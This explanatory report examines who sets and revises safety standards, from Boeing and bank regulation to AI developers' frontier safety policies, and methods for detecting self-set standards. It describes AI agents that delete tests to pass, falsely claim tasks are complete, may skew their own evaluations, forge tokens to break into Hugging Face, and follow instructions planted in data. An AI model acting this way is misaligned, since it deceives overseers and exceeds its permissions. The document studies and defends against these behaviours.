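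The new arrangement made the auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The government had not changed the pollution limits, so more accurate reports seem to have made the existing limits more effective.

The trial introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if the plants had still paid the auditors directly. The repeated measurements alone might have improved the reports, since an auditor who expects someone to check a reading has a reason to get it right, whoever pays.

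### The case for delegation

Delegation has advantages, most obviously that the firm usually knows its product best. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, though critical of how the FAA oversaw Boeing, points out that most aviation authorities delegate and that this gives them a pool of expertise. It adds that even extensive delegation doesn't in itself make flying less safe if the authority is sufficiently involved. AI developers that write their own safety thresholds could make the same argument about expertise.

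But a firm's knowledge helps the regulator only if the firm passes it on. The German banks apparently knew that some of their loans were riskier than they reported, because they charged more interest on them. Supervisors might have learned more from the interest rates than from the risk estimates, because a bank would have lost money by charging too little for risk but saved money by underreporting it. At Boeing, employees who acted for the FAA had to try to resolve difficulties within their own unit before involving the FAA's experts. The review team thought such procedures might keep concerns from reaching the FAA.

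Regulators also lack the staff to do everything themselves. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces the agency's power to delegate back to a 1958 law, and describes a 1960s programme that let certain companies approve changes to aircraft designs in order to reduce delays. An office of 45 people could not take over the work of 1,500, and if it tried, the most important documents would probably get less attention.

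The Gujarat trial suggests that a regulator with few staff can still get honest reports, because the technicians repeated only some of the measurements. This works well for chimney smoke, which a technician can measure again. A hazard class depends on judgments about how pilots will behave, and checking those judgments requires understanding the system. A regulator would do better to keep the few most important decisions of this kind for itself. The review team similarly recommended more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas. The FAA had at first kept responsibility for the MCAS documents, but it did not recognise how much depended on them.

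Finally, outsiders' rules can be crude. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn and colleagues' summary of their study, acknowledges that Basel I's flat charges penalised banks for holding very safe assets and distorted lending. The FAA's allowance of four seconds for a pilot to react was also an outside standard, and the evidence suggests that it was wrong.

Behn and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may work better. Their evidence only partly supports this, because it shows what went wrong under the models but does not measure how much the flat charges had cost. The output floor combines both approaches by letting banks use what they know about their borrowers while a cruder external rule limits how much they can gain from misjudging them. A regulator could similarly let a manufacturer choose the hazard class but require that no single faulty sensor can move the tail.

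## AI developers that write and revise their own safety thresholds

AI developers hold more of these powers than Boeing or the German banks did. The aviation regulator wrote the hazard classes, and supervisors had to approve the banks' models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves which abilities would make an AI model dangerous, at what level the danger begins, and what they will do when a model reaches that level. They publish these decisions in a *frontier safety policy*, named after frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day.

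In a safety threshold policy, an AI developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The developer states in advance what will follow if a model crosses the threshold, and tests its models or asks others to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development.

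The proposal here is a plan to train, use or release a model, and the overseers are the governments, customers and members of the public who rely on the developer's verdict. Models below the threshold are treated more leniently, so a developer can relax the standard by raising the threshold or by requiring weaker safeguards above it.

### Who holds which power

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to protect its public mission. The company's own experts assess the models and write a *risk report* every three to six months. The chief executive and the scaling officer then decide whether the report is adequate and whether development can continue.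 The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Outside reviewers can comment but have no veto. Anthropic must commission a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. People within Anthropic's own structure decide whether both conditions are met. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review and approve the reviewer. The trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

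At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and The Decoder reports that management makes the final decision.

These policies fit the definition of a self-set standard better than Boeing's hazard class did, because they can take effect without an outside party adopting them. A developer's board may restrain its executives, but it isn't an outside party, because it is responsible for the same company.

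### The pledge to pause

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a list of safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following alone, and a list of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do.

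The current version still requires delays in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must match their precautions. Neither rule applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most.

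Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest of its security standards "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also admits that it could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet. Doing so would also have relaxed the standard, but less noticeably.

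*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of Anthropic's failings, which includes the new version because it abandons the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. One could add that the problem of careless rivals was foreseeable in 2023, so Anthropic could have made a conditional promise from the start. People who relied on the original promise had reason to think it covered this situation.

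The new policy as a whole swaps some requirements for others, because it added risk reports and public goals that the old one did not require. The change to the pause rule alone is a relaxation, because the rule now allows the developer to train and release a highly capable model without adequate safeguards while rivals are level with it.

The change only partly resembles a correction. Anthropic's argument about rivals doesn't depend on any particular model, and the company made the change before reaching the levels in question. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research. Nobody outside the company made the decision, and there were no earlier models at those levels to reassess. The argument may well be right about whether pausing alone would help the world, but it doesn't show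 that a model without the safeguards is safe, and the old pledge had offered some assurance about that.

### A clause about competitors

OpenAI has kept its requirements but reserved the right to lower them. In an April 2025 update, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to assess that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

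Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, complains more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

The four conditions limit the clause, and publishing a rule for exceptions in advance is better than inventing an exception when the company needs one. But OpenAI decides whether each condition holds. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 65% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the competitor's model becomes more dangerous, because people who want to do harm can already use that model. The competitor's release is evidence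 about how much harm OpenAI's restraint would prevent, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's model has become safer.

### Redefining a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic logs each revision of its policy with a reason, so outsiders can at least see what it changed. Some revisions followed a failure to comply. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that frequent deadlines led to rushed and less thorough tests, which is plausible and would apply to any model. In May 2025, it first used a stricter set of safeguards, and in the same month it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the matching security standard had to stop. Other revisions tightened the policy, including the one that gave the trust its power over external reviews.

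The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. It is meant to catch the moment when AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems so much that progress feeds on itself. In the current version, a company whose models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would have crossed it. So would a company whose progress had doubled in pace, in the following sense. Let r be the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, b the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and f the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. The main condition is

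r ≥ 2 × max(b, f).

Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold referred to the pace of progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In July, it specified that the pace must be twice the fastest earlier rate, rather than twice what it would be without AI. Suppose a capability index has always risen by 15 points a year. Further gains are now harder to find, so the index would rise by only 6 points without AI, but with AI it still rises by 15. That is 2.5 times the rate without AI but no faster than before, so under the July wording Anthropic would not have crossed the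 threshold. Its reason is that a steady pace may stay steady, whereas the threshold is for self-reinforcing progress.

That is a sensible account of what the threshold is for. Still, fewer situations count as crossing it under the new wording than under the reading that wording excluded. The change took effect on 8 July, and the August risk report assessed Anthropic's models as they stood a week later. Assessing the same models under the earlier wording would show whether the change affected the verdict.

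### An outside check on the verdict

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's verdicts on this threshold. METR (2026) agreed that the risk described in the February report was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that emerged after the model was released.

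The August report's conclusion was less clear-cut. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic found it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks were low, but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

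METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores came from Anthropic's own version of a public capability index.

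Because the estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, a change in the burden of proof can reverse the verdict even if the threshold stays at 2. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, which this estimate could not support. Under the current policy, Anthropic treats the threshold for automated research as met if it determines that it is, and the same estimate doesn't require it to reach that finding.

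### When a developer reports its own crossing

Developers sometimes apply their thresholds against their own commercial interest. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, and the version OpenAI released more widely refuses advanced cyber requests. Weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

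A self-set threshold can evidently restrain the company that wrote it. An unfavourable result is also more informative than a favourable one, as with the self-set test in the worked example, because a developer loses sales by restricting a model. But the announcement followed a summer of widely reported hacking by AI agents, so OpenAI had other reasons for caution. One case is little evidence of how many threshold crossings a developer would fail to report.

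Two months later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. On 9 November, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

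The two statements are compatible, but together they leave the consequences unclear. Several duties in the policy, including the delays and the compulsory external review, apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the threshold. If the crossing is only a forecast, a reader cannot tell which model triggers these duties. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* relays a report that the company was also considering revising the policy again to keep humans in control of model development.

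On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said the delay would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or can see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The commentary concedes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore gives Anthropic a reason to describe its decisions truthfully, but it does not address where the safety thresholds should be.

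### Models that help to measure themselves

The evidence for these verdicts increasingly comes from the models under assessment. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings.

This is self-grading, and the result could be biased in either direction. A model that overrates its own work would make the share too high, which would prompt caution too early. A model that credits people with ideas it supplied would make the share too low, and nobody would be warned. Having people or another company's model rate a sample of the same work would help show whether the share is too high or too low.

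A model can also affect the tests themselves. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on the model's tests, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic recognised that a model with bad aims could distort its own measurements this way, though it did not think this one had. A model could also distort them without bad aims. If it misses a software fault that makes a dangerous task impossible to complete, it will fail the task and look safer than it is.

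Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, developers thoroughly consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. This is a recommendation for the whole industry and is not among Anthropic's own plans. Those plans include using AI to search the company's development records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, so one model may have to judge another much like it.

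Anthropic set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders to whom it offers rewards for doing so. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system had met this goal by 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the standard depended on the outsiders' findings, which it could not make worse. It did, however, run the reward programmes and decide how to compare the two sets of findings.

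### What the law adds

Governments have begun to require safety policies from AI developers, but they mostly let the developers set the thresholds. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

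The EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, goes a little further. It names risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control over AI and help with cyberattacks, and it often calls for independent evaluators. But each developer defines the level of risk it will accept. GovAI points out that company policies served as a foundation for these laws, so developers also had a way to influence the outside rules.

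The policy a company publicises may not be the one that binds it. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for legal requirements, which Calvin calls weaker than its main policy and criticises for having no binding provisions on models used inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly covers legal duties and leaves OpenAI free to define catastrophic risk differently in its Preparedness Framework. A court that enforced these compliance documents might therefore have no grounds to rule on a revision to the better-known policy.

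Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, but an auditor compares conduct with an existing standard, so a developer with a lax framework can pass even a strict audit. California's auditor registry covers who does the auditing. The Gujarat trial suggests that this can matter a great deal, but a registry alone would not stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, the companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies still set their own thresholds, and the external audit depends on their continued consent.

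### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would not set the thresholds, but they could watch the company make decisions, whereas a reviewer usually receives a finished report.

METR's work shows that an invited outsider can learn a lot that may not reach the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other companies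 how to go faster. That is a real drawback of publishing, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

There is some reason to rely on METR. It takes no payment for its evaluations and lives on donations, though companies give it free use of their models (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). It also published conclusions less favourable than Anthropic's own. The terms of review vary, however. A separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not, and it redacted nothing.

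In his November essay, Amodei called for laws requiring outside testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also proposed blocking the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If legislators wrote those thresholds, developers would no longer set their own standard, though they would still try to shape it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn, and Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

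## How self-set standards can be detected and blocked

An overseer, such as an evaluator inside a company, can look for a self-set standard by finding out who wrote and changed the standard, applying the old standard to the new work, and submitting work known to be bad to see whether it fails. All three methods miss some cases, so it is safer to also prevent whoever proposes a standard from putting one into force.

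### Records of who wrote and changed the standard

A *provenance record* lists who drafted each standard, who adopted it and who changed it later. Programmers who keep their tests in a version-control system already have most of this information. If an agent deletes a colleague's test of the largest-number function, the overseer can see from the record that the agent deleted it just before reporting success. The agent must not be able to edit the record.

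*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a stricter record for rules about sharing data. An agent may draft a rule, but a person has to approve it. The approval contains a hash of the exact draft, works only once and soon expires. A log stores the approver's name. If anyone changes the draft after approval, the hash no longer matches and the software blocks publication.

A record shows who adopted a standard, but not whether that person understood it. An approver who reads nothing leaves the same entry as one who spends an hour on the draft. Lee and Lee also point out that what an approver sees on the screen can differ from what a program reads in the same draft. The hash doesn't help with this, because the approver did approve that file.

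### Applying the old standard to the new work

When a proposer submits new work together with a changed standard, the overseer can check the work against both the old and new versions. If the agent has deleted the test on [−9, −4], for example, its function passes the new tests and fails the old ones, so the overseer can tell that the pass depends on the deletion even if she doesn't understand the tests.

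The comparison also flags changes that correct a faulty standard, as it would have for the agent that correctly reversed a faulty scikit-learn test. And if the agent wrote the first version of the standard, there is no earlier version to compare it with. Lee and Lee therefore send every first version to a fuller review with a checklist.

An agent can also loosen a standard before it needs to. Suppose a translation must score 90, and an agent submits one that scores 93 while lowering the threshold to 85. The translation passes under both thresholds, so comparing its results under the old and new ones shows no problem. The next translation scores 86 and also passes, because 85 is now the old threshold. To catch this, the overseer has to check each submission against the last standard that somebody other than the agent adopted.

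### Submitting known bad work

A *known-bad probe* is a piece of work that the overseer knows is wrong and submits to see whether the standard rejects it. For example, a function that always returns 1,000 would pass the test "not negative", showing that the test is too weak. The mutation and vacuity checks for formal specifications use the same idea.

SpecHarness, the system in *Who Holds the Pen?*, uses such probes before it lets any check block an agent. Its *validators* are small programs that each check one requirement. For one set of tasks, the researchers tested 278 candidate validators on a total of 1,946 cases: 834 that broke a requirement, 556 that met it, and 556 with missing inputs or technical failures. The validators gave the wrong result in 17 cases, and 250 validators qualified to block an agent. The cases that met the requirement matter because a validator that rejected everything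 would still be right about every case that broke it.

Probes give useful numbers only if they resemble the bad work that the overseer will receive. If a test rejects all 100 bad proposals drawn at random from that work, she can be 95% confident that it passes less than about 3% of such proposals. With 20 probes, the limit is about 14%. These figures don't apply if she invents the probes herself, because the agent may make a kind of mistake that she didn't think of.

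### Ninety edits to a data-sharing agreement

A standard can also weaken without any change to its text. Lee and Lee studied this in a *dataspace*, a network in which companies exchange data under agreements that software enforces. Agents have to obey the policies in these agreements but may also draft them. The researchers call this danger the *authorship hazard*.

One example is a certificate of origin, a trade document that states where goods come from. The agreement sorts the certificate's fields into three groups: public facts such as the country of origin, commercial quantities such as weight, and the identities of the companies involved. A customer's agent may read the first two groups for customs clearance, except the declared value. The software must remove the identities before the data reach the agent. Any sub-agent the customer's agent creates may read only the public facts.

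Suppose somebody reclassifies the consignee, the company receiving the goods, from an identity to a public fact. The policy still requires the software to remove all identities, but the consignee no longer counts as one. A reviewer might think the edit only corrects a label.

Lee and Lee tested 90 edits, having fixed their plan and software before they generated them. For each edit, they compared the agreement's decisions before and after on 344,512 possible requests. These cover every combination of seven requesters, eight purposes and 6,152 kinds of request:

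7 × 8 × (2 + 6 × 1,025) = 344,512.

Two of the 6,152 kinds are actions that always return the same information. The rest come from six actions, each of which can apply to 1,025 selections of fields. The comparison lists the difference between two acceptance sets, which is possible here because the researchers limited the number of requests.

Of the 90 edits, 75 changed what the agreement allowed or what the software had to do to the data, and the other 15 changed neither. Six of the 75 only moved a field to another group, and all six changed what was allowed. Moving an identity to the public facts group allowed 80 requests the agreement had refused, and moving it to the commercial quantities group allowed 64. After each of the six edits, the software also had to remove only two fields instead of three.

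The researchers then examined which edits an automatic check would send to reviewers. The basic check uses only the policy text and looks for six kinds of change, such as a new permission or a weaker prohibition. Some of its rules can be read narrowly or broadly. For example, removing a prohibition could mean only deleting it, or it could include weakening it in any way.

| Check | Missed, of 69 text edits that had an effect | Missed, of 6 reclassifications | Flagged, of 15 edits without effect |
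|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text, narrow reading | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Policy text, broad reading | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Policy text and classification, narrow reading | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy text and classification, broad reading | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The narrow reading missed 33 edits. Eighteen of them restricted a prohibition to fewer people, actions, purposes or fields without deleting it, and another ten switched off or narrowed the duty to remove identities. The broad reading caught all of these, but it also flagged every harmless edit.

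Lee and Lee acknowledge that a check that reads only the policy text was bound to miss the six reclassifications. Their experiment measures how much such an edit can change, but it doesn't show how often agents would attempt one, because the researchers constructed the edits themselves. They also applied each edit separately to a single agreement, in their own model of the rules. They propose keeping the classification in a central register and having two reviewers check every change, but they haven't built the register yet.

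Boeing's choice of a hazard class for MCAS similarly determined which rules applied without changing the text of any of them.

Lee and Lee's first test of their check shows that probes can mislead. On the narrow reading, the check flagged all 140 ordinary attacks in an earlier collection of drafts. An audit then found that some of the edits in that test repeated others or had no effect, and that the judging software ignored prohibitions. In a new test, the same reading missed almost half of the effective text edits. Even in the new test, one of the two researchers wrote the edits, the checks and the judging software. A second program agreed with that software on a set of artificial cases, but Lee and Lee note that this guards against coding errors, not against a misreading that both programs share.

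### Separating the certifier from the executor

Businesses have long tried to prevent such problems by dividing work among employees. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) turned commercial practice into a policy for protecting data. Under this policy, employees may change important records only through certified procedures, and whoever certifies a procedure may not execute it.

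Suppose a company pays its suppliers through a program that requires a delivery note for every invoice. A clerk who could both run the program and certify new versions of it could certify one without this requirement, then pay a friend for goods that never arrived. Under Clark and Wilson's rule, someone else has to certify the new version.

The rule fails if the two people conspire, or if the second certifies whatever the clerk provides. With AI agents, it can also fail when one copy of a model writes a program and another copy certifies the tests, because both may misread the request in the same way. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) groups agents and programs by the characteristics that matter for a decision. A company could use such groups to require that the certifier and the executor be different kinds of system, not just different copies of the same model. The software Gallo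 describes does not yet support rules that compare two parties this way.

### Why no algorithm can settle the general question

Dividing the powers once doesn't guarantee that they will stay divided, because people and programs can pass rights to each other. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modeled this with a table that has a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object, such as the right to read. A system has a fixed set of commands, each of which checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, rows or columns.

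In one example, anyone can create a file. The creator owns it and can let others read, write or execute it. Sam creates a file called Code and lets Joe execute it. Sam can later let Joe read it too, but Joe can never own it, because the only way to own a file is to create it, and Code already exists.

The *safety* question is whether any sequence of commands could give a right to somebody who should not have it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. The commands can simulate any computer program, using the table as memory, so a system can be built to leak a right exactly when the simulated program stops. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

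Particular systems can still have clear answers, as Sam and Joe's does. The researchers also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table. They call this class "not terribly realistic", and it excludes even Sam's files, because creating a file takes two changes, one to add a column and one to record the owner. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in a proof about how hard the question is to compute for this class.

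Whether an agent could ever gain the power to change its own standard is a safety question. If the agent and others can freely change rights, an overseer may have no reliable way to answer it.

### Removing the power to publish

Lee and Lee make the question answerable by denying the agent the act that puts a policy into force, which they call publishing. Let M be everything that publishing can change, namely the stored policies and the register that classifies the fields. They assume four conditions:

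1. Publishing is not among the agent's actions.
2. The publishing software requires an approval from the approval service.
3. No sequence of the agent's actions can produce such an approval.
4. Every agreement contains the policy that the data's owner has stored at that moment.

The first condition stops the agent from changing M directly. The second stops the software from publishing anything that lacks an approval, and the third stops the agent from approving its own draft. The fourth is necessary because agents also negotiate agreements, and without it a customer's agent could propose wider terms and obtain rights that the owner never published.

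Under these conditions, none of the agent's actions changes M, and the agent holds only rights that were in M when it received them. There is therefore no need to search through sequences of actions. No algorithm can decide the general question, but here the answer is always no. Lee and Lee call their result "shallow by design" because they avoid the difficulty by removing an action instead of analysing its effects.

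The 12 test negotiations, run on existing dataspace software, covered only the fourth condition. In four of them, the customer asked for wider terms. The owner's software accepted the requests but sent back agreements containing its own stored policy. The customer's software then rejected the agreements because they didn't match the requests. All three negotiations that ended in an agreement used the stored policy. One customer that quoted an old offer received a newer and wider policy, so the owner's stored policy sets the limit even when the customer saw a different offer.

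The other conditions depend on the security of the approval service and the publishing software. Lee and Lee cite OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used a flaw in a server inside the test environment to turn a forged administrator token into a valid one. They later stole the key used to sign such tokens. If an approval service had a similar flaw, the third condition would be false and the result would not hold.

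### Why the influence channel stays open

None of the four conditions limits what the agent writes in a draft. The agent cannot change M on its own, but M changes whenever a person approves a draft, which the agent may have written entirely. If reviewers approved everything, 75 of the 90 edits in the experiment would take effect.

This can happen even if the agent has no bad aims. The agent reads the owner's database to draft a policy, and a customer could have planted an instruction in a column name or sample value. The policy would then benefit the customer's own agents.

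Lee and Lee try to limit this influence by showing reviewers only what has changed since the last published version. An automatic check also sends risky changes to two approvers, each of whom may act on only a limited number in a given period. The rest wait in a queue whose length everyone can see, so pressure to approve without reading is visible.

Nobody has measured how often reviewers would notice that a "label correction" exposes the consignee. According to Lee and Lee, the best-known attempt to measure this for computer code used reviewers who had not consented, and the researchers withdrew their paper. A company could measure it by mixing known bad drafts into the review queue, if its reviewers had agreed.

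Blocking all of the agent's influence on the policy would defeat the purpose of having it write a draft. A reviewer who gave the draft no weight would have to write the policy herself, and the company uses the agent to avoid that.

### What review costs

Suppose N companies each submit λ drafts in a given period. A share π of the drafts are first versions, which always need the fuller review, and the check flags a share e of the rest. If there are K approvers and each can review C drafts per period, the queue stays under control only if

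N × λ × [π + (1 − π) × e] ≤ K × C.

Lee and Lee assume that an approver can review 20 drafts per period and must review every first version, plus any later version the check flags. If each company submits 0.2 drafts per period, 5% of them are first versions, and the check flags 71% of the rest, each company needs 0.145 reviews per period. One approver can then serve 138 companies. If each company instead submits one draft per period and all are first versions, one approver can serve 20. These were the highest and lowest numbers across the cases they simulated.

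The 71% comes from the earlier collection of 380 drafts, 290 of which were attacks or other planted problems. In ordinary use, most drafts would be harmless. Lee and Lee estimate that the check would flag about 3% of drafts if 99% were harmless and few of those changed a classification. One approver could then serve about 1,300 companies in the first example. But these estimates use the narrow reading of the rules, which missed 33 effective edits. The researchers haven't measured how many drafts reviewers would receive under the broad reading.

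Each company could also review its own drafts, with central approvers reviewing only changes to the classification, the register and the automatic check. Based on the earlier collection's figures, three central approvers could then serve 292 companies at 0.6 drafts per company, compared with 100 to 250 if they reviewed everything. They could serve many more if such changes are rare.

Looking up the current agreement before every action also slows the system. In the researchers' tests, it added about 20 milliseconds per action, or one second over 50 actions. Reusing each lookup result for five seconds removed nearly all of this delay but let through 99 actions after the owner had withdrawn permission.

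### Letting outside evidence decide completion

An approved standard has little effect if the agent alone decides whether to follow it. When Lee and Lee relied only on instructions telling the agent to remove identities, the identities reached the model in all 105 cases because nothing had removed them beforehand. When a program removed the fields first, the identities reached the model in none of the cases. The program still failed in all seven further cases where a check could find the protected value in places such as free text or a scanned document. In a separate study, 27 of the 52 answers that revealed a protected value were refusals that quoted it.

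SpecHarness applies the same principle to the question of whether a job is finished. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns the agent's instructions into a list of obligations, each linked to its source.
2. An obligation becomes mandatory if a qualified validator can check it. Vague or subjective ones remain advice.
3. The agent plans and does the work, and the software blocks certain forbidden actions.
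4. The software inspects the results and records whether each mandatory obligation is met, along with the versions of the files it inspected.
5. If one of those files changes, the record goes out of date and the validator has to run again.
6. The agent can finish only when every mandatory obligation has an up-to-date pass.

In one task, an agent must build a web page that uses a local copy of a charting library. The validator looks for the library file and checks that the page uses it. The agent's statement that it has installed the library does not affect the record. If the agent edits the page after passing, the pass no longer counts.

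The researchers tested seven models on SkillsBench, which contains 87 practical tasks, and GuideBench, which contains 1,042 decisions under written guidelines. On SkillsBench, agents working without SpecHarness claimed to have finished a task 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than they passed the official tests. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| | SkillsBench, agent alone | SkillsBench, with SpecHarness | GuideBench, agent alone | GuideBench, with SpecHarness |
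|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the official tests | 61.1% | 73.1% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| Accepted as complete but failed them | 32.8% | 12.8% | 13.8% | 6.9% |
| Requirements not met | 17.4% | 9.3% | 10.4% | 5.0% |

The range of 28.7 to 37.9 points may be too low. According to the paper, every valid run without SpecHarness ended with an accepted claim of completion, so the gap should equal the failure rate. On SkillsBench, the two are equal for three models, but for the other four the reported gap is 7 to 14 points smaller than the failure rate. If every valid run did end with an accepted claim, the largest gap is about 47 points.

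SpecHarness produced more good work, but it was less successful at rejecting bad work. On SkillsBench, 26.9% of runs with SpecHarness failed the official tests, and the system accepted nearly half of these (12.8% of all runs). On GuideBench, it accepted about 79% of the bad work. Even if it accepted all the good work, good work would be only about 2.1 times as likely to be accepted as bad work on SkillsBench, and 1.3 times as likely on GuideBench. An overseer can be more confident in accepted work than before, but largely because the agents received feedback and repaired their mistakes.

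The best evidence that it matters who decides comes from a version of SpecHarness in which validator results no longer controlled the official record. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, the share of runs that the system accepted but that failed the tests rose from 6.9% to 25.3%, while the pass rate fell only from 85.1% to 81.6%. The researchers did not give the versions equal computing time, so the comparison is not exact. In 248 trials, they also changed a file or other input after a successful check. SpecHarness never relied on the outdated result, whereas a version without the rule in step 5 always did.

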